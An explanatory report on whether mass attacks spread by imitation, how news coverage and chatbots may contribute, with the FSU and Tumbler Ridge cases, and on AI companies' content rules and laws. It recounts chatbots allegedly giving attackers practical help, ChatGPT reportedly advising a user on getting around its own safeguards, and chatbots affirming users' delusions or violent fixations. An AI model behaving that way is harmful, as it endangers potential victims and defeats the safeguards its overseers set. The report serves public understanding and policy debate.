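λ is the expected number of attacks per day at time t, and μ is the background rate. The sum adds the extra risk from every earlier attack, each with its own date tᵢ. n is the number of further attacks that one attack directly prompts, and τ is the average length of the increase in days. For mass killings with firearms, Towers and colleagues estimated that n is at least 0.30 and τ is 13 days.

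If the background rate is 26 attacks a year, or 0.071 a day, then in the model the daily rate rises to 0.094 just after an attack, about a third higher. It falls to 0.080 after 13 days and is almost back to normal after a month. In total, each attack leads to an average of 0.30 more. Since those additional attacks can prompt others, ten background attacks would eventually lead to about four more, and 30% of all attacks would be due to contagion.

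If attacks had no influence on one another, the data would favour the contagion model this strongly only about 15 times in 10,000. However, the model infers contagion from the dates alone, so any factor it leaves out that clusters attacks within a few weeks would look like contagion.

Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce, according to the review *When severe violence becomes a script*. Chance produces more clusters than most people expect. If 26 attacks fall at random over a year, the average gap is two weeks, but about ten of them will come within a week of the one before and would look like copycat attacks to people reading the news.

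The review argues that studies in this field do not directly contradict one another, because some test whether the rate of attacks rises and others test whether one attacker influenced another. That doesn't resolve this disagreement, since both groups tested whether attacks cluster in time. Differing definitions of "mass shooting" may explain more of it. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) points out that the term has no rigorous definition. If one attack kills four people and another a week later kills three, a researcher who requires four deaths counts only the first, while one who requires three counts both and sees a cluster.

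The estimate of 0.30 is therefore much less secure than the estimate of a 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide, which comes from 14 studies. A few attackers may still imitate earlier ones. The review cites Dubow and colleagues, who consider the population evidence mixed but think that publicised shootings evidently serve as models for some people. A few such attackers in a decade would do great harm to their victims but would be very hard to detect in a time series.

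### News coverage and the No Notoriety campaign

Even if attacks cluster, news coverage may not be the reason. To find out, researchers need to compare attacks that received a lot of coverage with attacks that received little, but the two groups differ in other ways. Journalists write more about attacks with more victims, and those attacks might also prompt imitation through word of mouth or online forums.

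The economists Jetter and Walker used competing news to get around this problem. When an earthquake abroad dominates the evening news, for example, a shooting at home gets less airtime for reasons unrelated to the shooting itself. If fewer attacks follow than after similar shootings with full coverage, the coverage is the likely cause. The method assumes that the earthquake affects would-be attackers only by changing the news, which seems reasonable. But it measures only the effect of the coverage that other news displaces, and someone already fascinated by attackers will probably find the story anyway.

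Direct comparisons of coverage and attacks have given conflicting results. Fox and colleagues, whose work the same review summarises, found that shootings increase coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* found a significant link between online coverage of the most recent attack and the incidence of mass shootings. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the order of events, which matters because online news and mass shootings could both have increased over the years for separate reasons. However, the researchers could not measure what people saw on social networks, and they included only coverage of the latest attack.

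No Notoriety is an American campaign founded by the parents of a man killed in a mass shooting in 2012. It asks journalists to use an attacker's name and picture as little as possible, not to publish the attacker's own statements and videos, and to give more attention to the victims. It makes an exception when the police are still looking for a suspect. Its requests resemble suicide reporting guidelines, but they are meant to deter people who want fame as well as people who identify with an attacker.

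The evidence for the campaign is indirect. Threat-assessment specialists, who evaluate whether a person is likely to become violent, have long known that some attackers emulate earlier ones and seek fame, but that doesn't show that leaving out a name prevents attacks. The studies by Towers and by Lankford and Tomek counted attacks and did not compare reports that named the attacker with reports that didn't. A fame-seeker might be satisfied with worldwide coverage of the attack, and admirers will circulate the name online even if newspapers omit it.

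Readers lose little when news reports name an attacker less often. They can still learn how many people died, which warnings the authorities missed and what the attacker asked a chatbot. A complete ban on names would be harder to defend, because it could hinder reporters and relatives who want to check what the police knew about the attacker beforehand.

### Violent films, games and copied crimes

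Studies of films and games examine more broadly whether depictions of violence make ordinary viewers and players more violent. Kye Allen, a researcher on extremism, writes in *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025) that research has found no such effect on the average player of violent video games. Researchers still dispute whether games affect milder forms of aggression, but crime figures are hard to reconcile with a large effect on serious violence. The rate of violent crime in the United States roughly halved between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, while violent games became far more realistic and more popular. Crime fell for many reasons unrelated to games, so the decline could hide a small harmful effect.

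The research could also miss an effect limited to a few people. If a game has 50 million players and makes one of them commit a serious assault each year, no survey of players will detect it. The research is a good reason not to ban violent games or treat their players as suspects, but it can't rule out that a particular attacker took an idea from a game.

Investigators need a different kind of evidence to establish that someone copied a crime, and the criminologist Ray Surette has proposed several signs to look for. The depiction must come first, the crime should share its theme and specific details, and the offender may have watched it repeatedly. Statements by the offender or people who know them can also support the link. Without such criteria, almost any young man's crime could be blamed on a violent film he had watched. The criminologist Helfgott found that research on copycat crime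 is mostly anecdotal.

Surette also found that a minority of prisoners say they once attempted a crime they had seen depicted, usually borrowing its technique. He concludes that copying is more common in theft and other crimes committed for gain, where media can supply usable instructions. It is rarer in violence that expresses anger or hatred, because few people have the motive, even if they know how. If he is right, chatbots that give practical help are more worrying for fraud or burglary than for mass shootings. The two attacks below are the best-documented cases for testing that view.

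### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (FSU). The accused, an FSU student, has pleaded not guilty to murder. His trial has been delayed until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence.

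WCTV, a local television station, obtained the attacker's ChatGPT conversations from prosecutors. According to Mother Jones, they included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters in court, and practical questions, one of which he asked minutes before the shooting. ChatGPT answered that question and offered to adapt its answer further.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT gave the student practical advice for the attack. He opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said that if a person had given the same answers, prosecutors would have charged that person with murder. He acknowledged that it was uncertain whether the company could be criminally liable. To convict a person who gave such advice, prosecutors would have to prove what that person knew or intended, and it is unclear who at OpenAI, if anyone, knew about these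 conversations before the attack.

The widow of one of the men killed in the FSU shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She argues that the company should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific, imminent plan. Authorities also say that ChatGPT told the student what draws more media attention to an attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

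OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

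As in the Raine case, the availability of the same information elsewhere is relevant to how much difference ChatGPT made, but ChatGPT can also answer follow-up questions, which a library manual can't. Its replies probably changed little if they only saved the gunman a few minutes of searching, but they could have changed a great deal if they corrected a mistake at the last moment, even though each fact was public.

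Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. A federal judge later returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party safeguards (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

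Besides the shooting, that request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organisations' servers, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). A ban on use by minors would not have affected the accused student, who was an adult, so the case for it must rest on other evidence.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account because she described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees discussed telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead.

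She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the first. Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards and had praised a piece of equipment she had made, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The second of these reports relied on unnamed sources. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

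Survivors and victims' families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September and said that OpenAI had refused to give it the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

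OpenAI had by then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the earlier suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The unredacted text of its arguments became public on 7 December (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report.

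The plaintiffs say updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer version after a series of cautious answers, said she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If that is right, the safeguards were working better by then, but they may also have led her to use a competitor. If she did switch, her ChatGPT conversations are only part of the evidence about what chatbots told her.

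Both sides can cite the 1,800 refusals. They show that ChatGPT often identified requests it should not answer. But if it refused 95% of such requests, it still answered about 95, and a few harmful answers could matter more than all the refusals. A company might also be expected to notice a user whom its system has refused hundreds of times. The total does not separate requests related to an attack from others, such as the violent sexual fantasies that the plaintiffs say she asked for.

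The comparison with a psychotherapist raises two difficulties for the plaintiffs. A therapist has a professional relationship with a patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it never meets. The therapist's duty also depends on an identifiable victim, and it's not clear that the flagged conversations named one. But OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for violence, and the flagged conversations alarmed its employees enough that they discussed calling the police. A court could find that this created some duty without treating every software company as a therapist.

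Even with a duty to warn, it is unclear whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about some of her earlier behaviour and had once taken guns from her home, which they later returned. She had also been hospitalised involuntarily. Another report might have led someone to connect these facts, or it might have been filed without any follow-up.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to publicly file the court documents that quote the conversations. She allowed them to remove operational guidance about weapons or explosives and references to other people. The parties still had to make proposals about sealing the complete logs. The order makes most of the other quoted material public, including any passages in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the attacker. This lets the public judge OpenAI's conduct, but it also gives admirers of attackers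 new material, so journalists should describe the conversations rather than reprint long extracts.

### Curiosity, fame and practical help

The accused FSU student's conversations reportedly contained three different kinds of message: questions about past attackers, questions about publicity and requests for practical help. His question about what happened to earlier school shooters suggests that he had learned of them elsewhere and was thinking about their fate. The question is consistent with imitation, but a law student or an anxious pupil might also ask it. A chatbot that refused to discuss past shootings would fail these people and prevent very little, because encyclopedias and newspapers cover the same events.

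An answer about what attracts media attention is more troubling in this context. It contains no instructions for using a weapon, and a journalism lecturer could reasonably ask for the same information. But it describes the reward, and how to increase it, to someone who wants to be famous. In Bandura's experiments, children who saw an aggressor punished were less likely to imitate the aggression. Seeing an attacker become famous may make imitation more likely for a person who values fame more than life.

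A request for practical help is the clearest reason for concern, but many such requests are innocent, such as a gun owner's question about a weapon or a student's question about their campus. The combination of suicidal thoughts, interest in school shooters and practical questions should alert a chatbot. A friend who had heard all three would connect them, but ChatGPT could do so only if they appeared in one conversation or its memory carried them from one to the next.

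A Mother Jones reporter tested this weakness in spring 2026 by asking ChatGPT for practical information that an attacker could use. ChatGPT gave detailed advice, and it did so again, with encouragement, when the reporter added a remark that should have raised suspicion. The test shows that ChatGPT could give such advice to a user who did not state a violent purpose. Two questions to one chatbot are too few to estimate a failure rate, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

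Finnish authorities say that a teenager who attacked three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, about both past mass killings and practical matters. A lawsuit against Google mainly alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot pushed a man with delusions towards a mass attack, which he did not carry out, and then towards suicide. Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence and that it had referred the man to a crisis line many times.

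### What threat-assessment practitioners report

Mother Jones interviewed five leading threat-assessment practitioners in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. They described a growing number of dangerous cases involving chatbot use, some with products other than ChatGPT. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, calls the pattern "facilitated fixation". She says vulnerable people looking for validation can now also get, within minutes, a plan they could not have put together themselves.

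Another practitioner, who has psychiatric expertise, had seen these effects in about half a dozen recent cases. He said that technical answers gave insecure people an intoxicating feeling of power. This challenges Surette's view that instructions matter less when motive is the main obstacle. If practical answers make a person feel more capable and less alone, they may also strengthen the motive, so even a purely technical reply could encourage an attack.

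The practitioners who gave these accounts have seen evidence that researchers cannot obtain, but their accounts can't show how often chatbots contribute to violence. Practitioners meet people who have already alarmed someone, not the many who discussed violent thoughts with a chatbot and then calmed down. Cases involving chatbots would also increase as more people used them, even if the chatbots influenced nobody. If chatbot use rose from 5% to 50% among dangerous people and everyone else alike, practitioners would see ten times as many such cases. One of those interviewed similarly said that individual examples do not prove the technology alone can cause violence.

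The practitioners may also be missing cases. Most of the half-dozen known cases involved threats to workplaces, and investigators discovered the chatbot use only after they had begun investigating the person for other reasons. Companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff usually keep the conversations private from OpenAI, and one of the practitioners said most employers don't know to look for such messages.

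Better detection would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and an automated system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag about 80,000 innocent people, or nearly 900 for each attacker it caught. Human reviewers can dismiss most of these flags, but they see only what the user typed. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, warns that police have responded badly to many reports. An unexpected visit from armed officers could endanger someone who is suicidal.

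Even so, German believes companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm. A company can be responsible for what its chatbot writes without having to report every disturbing message to the police. A threat-assessment team could also review a case before the police do, and ask a school or family for context that the conversation log lacks.

### Chatbots that play real killers

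Allen reports that thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on real murderers, including school shooters, on Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. Other users created chatbots based on victims of violent crime.

Allen thinks most of this is morbid curiosity, or a new form of the fascination that once led people to write admiring letters to murderers in prison. He sees no reason to believe that talking to such a chatbot generally leads to violence. He worries about a small number of people with severe mental health problems who may become attached to a character that agrees with them. He also cites Matt Kriner, who studies digital extremism, as saying would-be attackers have recreated and talked to chatbots based on notorious school shooters.

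That last observation does not show that the chatbots made anyone more dangerous, because people who build a chatbot of an attacker already admire the attacker. Members of the communities Graphika studied also admired attackers before they made their videos. But identification with an attacker is one of the proposed causes of imitation, and a chatbot that answers in the attacker's name could strengthen it more than a photograph or a news report. Such a chatbot also undermines the purpose of No Notoriety, because it can keep answering in the attacker's name after newspapers stop printing the attacker's picture.

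Allen compares chatbots with films and novels. A few attackers have been obsessed with a popular film or identified with the hero of a novel, although millions of others enjoyed the same works harmlessly and nothing in them called for violence. A disturbed film viewer has to supply the delusion alone, whereas a chatbot may repeat and affirm its user's delusion. Allen also cites a study suggesting that agreeable replies can make people's attitudes more extreme and make them more overconfident.

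From this he concludes that radicalisation by chatbot, though extremely rare, is far more likely than violence inspired by a film, but his examples don't establish that. He describes four incidents in which AI was allegedly involved, one of them a foiled plot. With 800 million ChatGPT users, that is one incident per 200 million people. If 100 million people have seen a film that inspired one attack, the film's rate is twice as high. The comparison is crude, because the film's figure covers decades and most people use chatbots for things like homework or recipes. A fairer comparison would count only people who talk to a chatbot at length about violence, but nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

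The argument about how chatbots differ from films is more convincing than the claim about numbers. Unlike a novel's hero, a chatbot can tell a user that he is right to hate his classmates. It can also tell him that he is wrong and ask whether he has talked to anyone about it. For the few users Allen worries about, the reply they get probably matters more than whose name the character has.

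## What AI companies' rules and the law now say

A content policy is a company's rules on what its AI model may produce, for whom and in what context. OpenAI has changed its rules several times since the Raine family sued it in August 2025, and most of the changes concern teenagers. The rules now appear in several documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* apply to everyone who uses its products or builds on its models. The November 2025 version bans "dangerous challenges for minors" and exposing minors to graphic self-harm or violence. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In March 2026 the company also published policies that other developers can use to filter what teenagers write and read.

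### OpenAI's teen safety policies

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced six policies covering graphic violence and sex, harmful ideas about body image, dangerous activities (including online challenges), role-play with romantic or violent themes, and products that only adults may buy. OpenAI wrote each policy as a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download that sorts content into categories such as safe and unsafe.

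Most older classifiers learn from examples. Staff label thousands of messages according to a policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels without ever receiving the policy itself. If the company changes the policy, it has to train the classifier again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the developer supplies the written policy each time. With the instructions in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the developer of a homework app could use the policy on dangerous activities like this:

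1. The developer takes the policy, which contains labels and examples, and adapts it to the app.
2. The app sends the policy to the classifier together with the content to check, such as a teenager's message, a chatbot's draft reply or a whole conversation.
3. The classifier works out how the policy applies, then returns a label and its reasoning.
4. The app uses the label to block the reply, send it to a person for review, or simply record it.
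5. Before changing the policy's wording, the developer runs the new version on a set of test examples to see whether the classifier still labels them correctly.

Small differences in a policy's wording can change how such a filter treats fiction, news and education. Suppose a developer's policy bans all "content about dangerous challenges". The classifier should block a dare, but also a news report about an injured boy, a teacher's safety lesson and a short story in which a girl refuses to take part. If the policy instead bans only giving instructions for a challenge or urging anyone to try it, the report, the lesson and the story should all pass unless they are detailed enough to serve as instructions. The narrower policy would still have blocked Alexa's reply to the ten-year-old, because it consisted of instructions. Developers can make OpenAI's policy broader or narrower, so two apps that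 both use it may treat the same story differently.

The classifier also makes mistakes. OpenAI tested it by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger version scored 46.3% and the company's internal tool scored 52.2%. If the test used six policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 88% accuracy on each policy. But the test came before the teen policies, so it does not show how accurately the classifier applies them.

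OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and expensive to run. For self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to find content that may be relevant, then a reasoning model to review it.

Developers can choose whether to use the teen policies and what happens when the classifier flags something. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the policies, called them a "meaningful safety floor", but they can protect only users of apps that adopt them. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reports that teenagers and other users have repeatedly got around safety features by persistent probing.

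Another adviser, Mathilde Cerioli of the organisation everyone.AI, described content policies as a first step. Her organisation has written an additional policy on chatbot behaviour, covering risks such as exclusivity and overreliance. This addresses a gap, because if a chatbot takes the place of a teenager's friends over several months, as the Raine family alleges, most of its messages could still pass a filter for dangerous content.

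### The Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

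The revision changed less than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The red lines in the December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* include a ban on using its models to facilitate acts of violence and terrorism. The order of authority determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict:

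| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, sometimes depending on the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that built the app | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the chatbot | OpenAI or the developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but cannot override a root rule by explaining that the answer is for a novel. The December version cites self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model could cause simply by doing what a user asks.

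When the user is a teenager, OpenAI's system can instruct the model to follow additional Under-18 Principles. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects on which the model should take extra care, including suicide and self-harm, dangerous activities, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Secrecy is also an issue in the Raine complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family find out about his suicidal thoughts.

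Since OpenAI's instructions outrank the user's, a 15-year-old should not be able to cancel these protections by typing that she is 25. But they apply only if OpenAI knows or guesses that she is a teenager. To judge age, it relies on the age people give when they sign up, on parental controls, and on software that predicts age from how someone uses ChatGPT. If she lied about her age and the software classifies her as an adult, she gets the adult rules.

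The Spec has long treated self-harm and fictional violence differently. The headings in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* show that the February 2025 version told models not to encourage self-harm but allowed gore in appropriate contexts. An adult novelist could get help with a bloody battle scene, for example. Context matters less for teenagers. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the December 2025 rules forbid first-person romantic or sexual role-play with them, even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

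Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case might be a novelist who writes to ChatGPT about his own despair for a month, then asks for help with a realistic scene of his hero's suicide. Each request would be acceptable from someone else. The new version includes guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, which should help the model connect the scene with the despair. Mowshowitz also found that the new version's explanation of the purpose of root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. He considers this a bad change, though he says most of the key elements remain.

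### Suicide in teenagers' creative writing

On 16 September 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. He wrote that ChatGPT should help adults write stories that depict a suicide, but by default should not give them instructions for suicide.

OpenAI had a practical reason for including fiction in its ban. It says Adam Raine used fiction as an excuse to get past some warnings, which won't work if ChatGPT refuses such stories to every teenager it recognises. A flat ban is also easier to apply than a rule requiring the model to detect when a story has become a set of instructions, particularly in a long conversation.

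The ban also has drawbacks. A 16-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* may want to write a new final scene, and another may want to write about surviving a crisis of her own. The ban excludes stories of recovery, which may help readers, as well as stories of death. Evidence of harm from popular television dramas is also weak evidence about the effects of a story that one teenager writes for a class. A rule that excluded methods and romanticised deaths from all stories, but allowed grief and recovery, would fit this evidence better if models could follow it reliably.

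OpenAI's later Under-18 Principles are less absolute. They call for extra care when models discuss suicide, which implies that models will sometimes discuss it. A teenager who writes that a friend has died needs an answer, and a refusal might discourage her from asking anyone else.

Altman also said that OpenAI would try to contact a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) reviewed company policies as of February 2026 in *AI and Suicide Prevention* and knew of no AI company that referred suicide or self-harm cases to the police.

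### Limits on describing past attacks

In October 2026 OpenAI extended its restrictions on depiction to adults, but for mass attacks rather than suicide. ChatGPT is to give less detail about past attacks and attackers, even if the detail is available on other websites. The limits cover the weapons and equipment used, how the attackers obtained them, and detailed comparisons of the harm done. They apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

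Limiting comparisons makes some sense if attackers want to outdo earlier ones, because a ranking by number of victims shows the number they would have to exceed. Historians and crime reporters can still look up such facts, though less conveniently, but so can would-be attackers, which limits the rule's benefit. The rule will prevent the most harm if the danger lies in getting these facts from a compliant chatbot during a longer conversation, and little if the facts alone are enough to encourage an attack.

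EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give teenagers less operational detail about weapons and security systems, even in conversations that seem harmless. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm violence, or how to approach a trusted adult. ChatGPT may end conversations with users of any age who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend their accounts if this happens repeatedly.

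Suspending an account could stop a chatbot from reinforcing a user's fixation. It could also remove the only place where an isolated person talks about it, or the user could open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned her first. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous, we can't tell whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

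Rules for teenagers protect them only if the product applies them. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is run by Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, they received no alerts. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

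OpenAI disputes the findings and says that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the alerts might work for families who have used them for longer. But a parent who turns on the alerts because of a worrying evening would reasonably expect them to work that night.

### How other companies' rules compare

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their review for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose 145 partner organisations include companies, universities and charities. The table summarises what they found in public documents about the main AI companies in February 2026.

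| Company | Approach to suicide and self-harm | Rules on age |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources; audits aim to stop Claude agreeing with hopeless thoughts | Adults only |
| DeepSeek | No mention in its terms of use | Refers to national laws |
| Google | If Gemini detects a high probability of self-harm, it shows crisis resources and does not continue | Parental controls for age 13 and under |
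| Meta | Offers developers a classifier, Llama Guard, that can block harmful replies | A separate approach for teenagers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT expresses empathy, may offer calming exercises, and directs people to professional care | Teen protections |
| xAI | Bans promoting or facilitating harm to human life; Grok reportedly gives crisis resources inconsistently | 13 and over, with a mode for children |

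Google and OpenAI differ most clearly in what happens after a model recognises danger. Ending the exchange prevents the model from giving a harmful answer later, when its safeguards may have weakened. Saltz and Leibowicz object that this may not be adequate support by clinical standards, and that cutting someone off in a crisis may do harm. Clinicians try to hand a patient over to another service in person, and rather than only giving a telephone number, they work with the patient on a written plan of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

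That is a good argument for continuing the conversation only if the model can do it well. The companies' documents describe their methods more clearly than their results. To choose between the two approaches, researchers would need to know how often users contacted a crisis line and how they were doing a few days later.

Meta's approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's teen policies, because developers who build on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, can leave out Llama Guard. In November 2025, Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, took a stricter course and stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Restricting these conversations, rather than trying to make every reply safe, could prevent the attachment that Garcia alleged, but only for teenagers the company correctly identifies as under 18.

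### The UK's Online Safety Act

Company rules are voluntary and can change at any time. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes legal duties, which the regulator, Ofcom, enforces with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025, cover encouraging or assisting suicide, a crime whatever the age of the person encouraged. The duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025.

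The Act's most serious category of content harmful to children includes content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-harm, along with pornography and similar content about eating disorders. Social media services must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering content in this category. The next category includes content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for challenges and stunts highly likely to cause serious injury. Services have to protect only children in age groups at risk from this content. The same category includes realistic depictions of serious violence, even against fictional creatures. Ofcom might have to decide whether cartoon violence, such as the torture of a vegetable character, counts as realistic.

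Articles by recognised news publishers are exempt. A newspaper could therefore post a detailed report of a suicide on social media without making the platform responsible under these duties, even if the report broke every reporting guideline.

Parliament wrote the Act for services where users share content with one another and for search engines. A chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search engine, and a service that lets users publish the characters they create can count as a sharing service. A companion chatbot that only holds private conversations may be neither. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee that, as she understood her officials' work, the Act did not cover all chatbots.

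Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (February 2026) called on the government to explain which chatbots the Act leaves out and why, and to extend it to all of them, including companions. The charity also wants Ofcom to publish guidance for chatbot companies and to monitor what happens when people become attached to a chatbot and then suddenly lose it. It supports keeping emotionally responsive companions away from minors altogether.

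Samaritans is right that the distinction makes little sense for self-harm, because dangerous instructions put a teenager at the same risk whether a chatbot found them on a website or generated them from its training. Extending the Act would still leave Ofcom to judge whether a company's testing and safeguards were good enough, because it can remove a harmful video permanently but can't review every possible chatbot reply in advance.

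### California and Australia

California has a law specifically for companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. An operator may offer such a chatbot only if it has a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish this procedure on its website. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must also make clear that it is not one.

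If the operator knows a user is a minor, the law also requires the chatbot to remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. A child who uses a chatbot for 40 minutes every night might never see a reminder. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend only on the state.

SB 243 exempts some products, including customer-service bots and simple voice assistants in speakers. The version of Alexa that suggested the dangerous challenge in 2021 would probably have been exempt. Even for the products it covers, the law concerns suicide and self-harm, not stunts or attacks.

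From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure could rise because more users were in crisis or because operators got better at detecting them, and it won't show whether users contacted those services.

Australia relies on industry codes, which its eSafety Commissioner can enforce with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 are meant to keep children from pornography, high-impact violence and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The codes cover companion chatbots. Services with a high risk of producing such material must check users' ages. Age checks make the protection depend less on companies guessing who is a child, but adults may have to prove their age before discussing something very private.

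### Depiction, instruction and encouragement in the rules

Almost all of these rules restrict instruction and encouragement. They differ mainly in how they treat depiction.

| Rule | Depiction | Instruction | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on suicide, for adults | Allowed in fiction | Restricted | Restricted |
| ChatGPT on suicide, for teenagers (September 2025) | Restricted, even in fiction | Restricted | Restricted |
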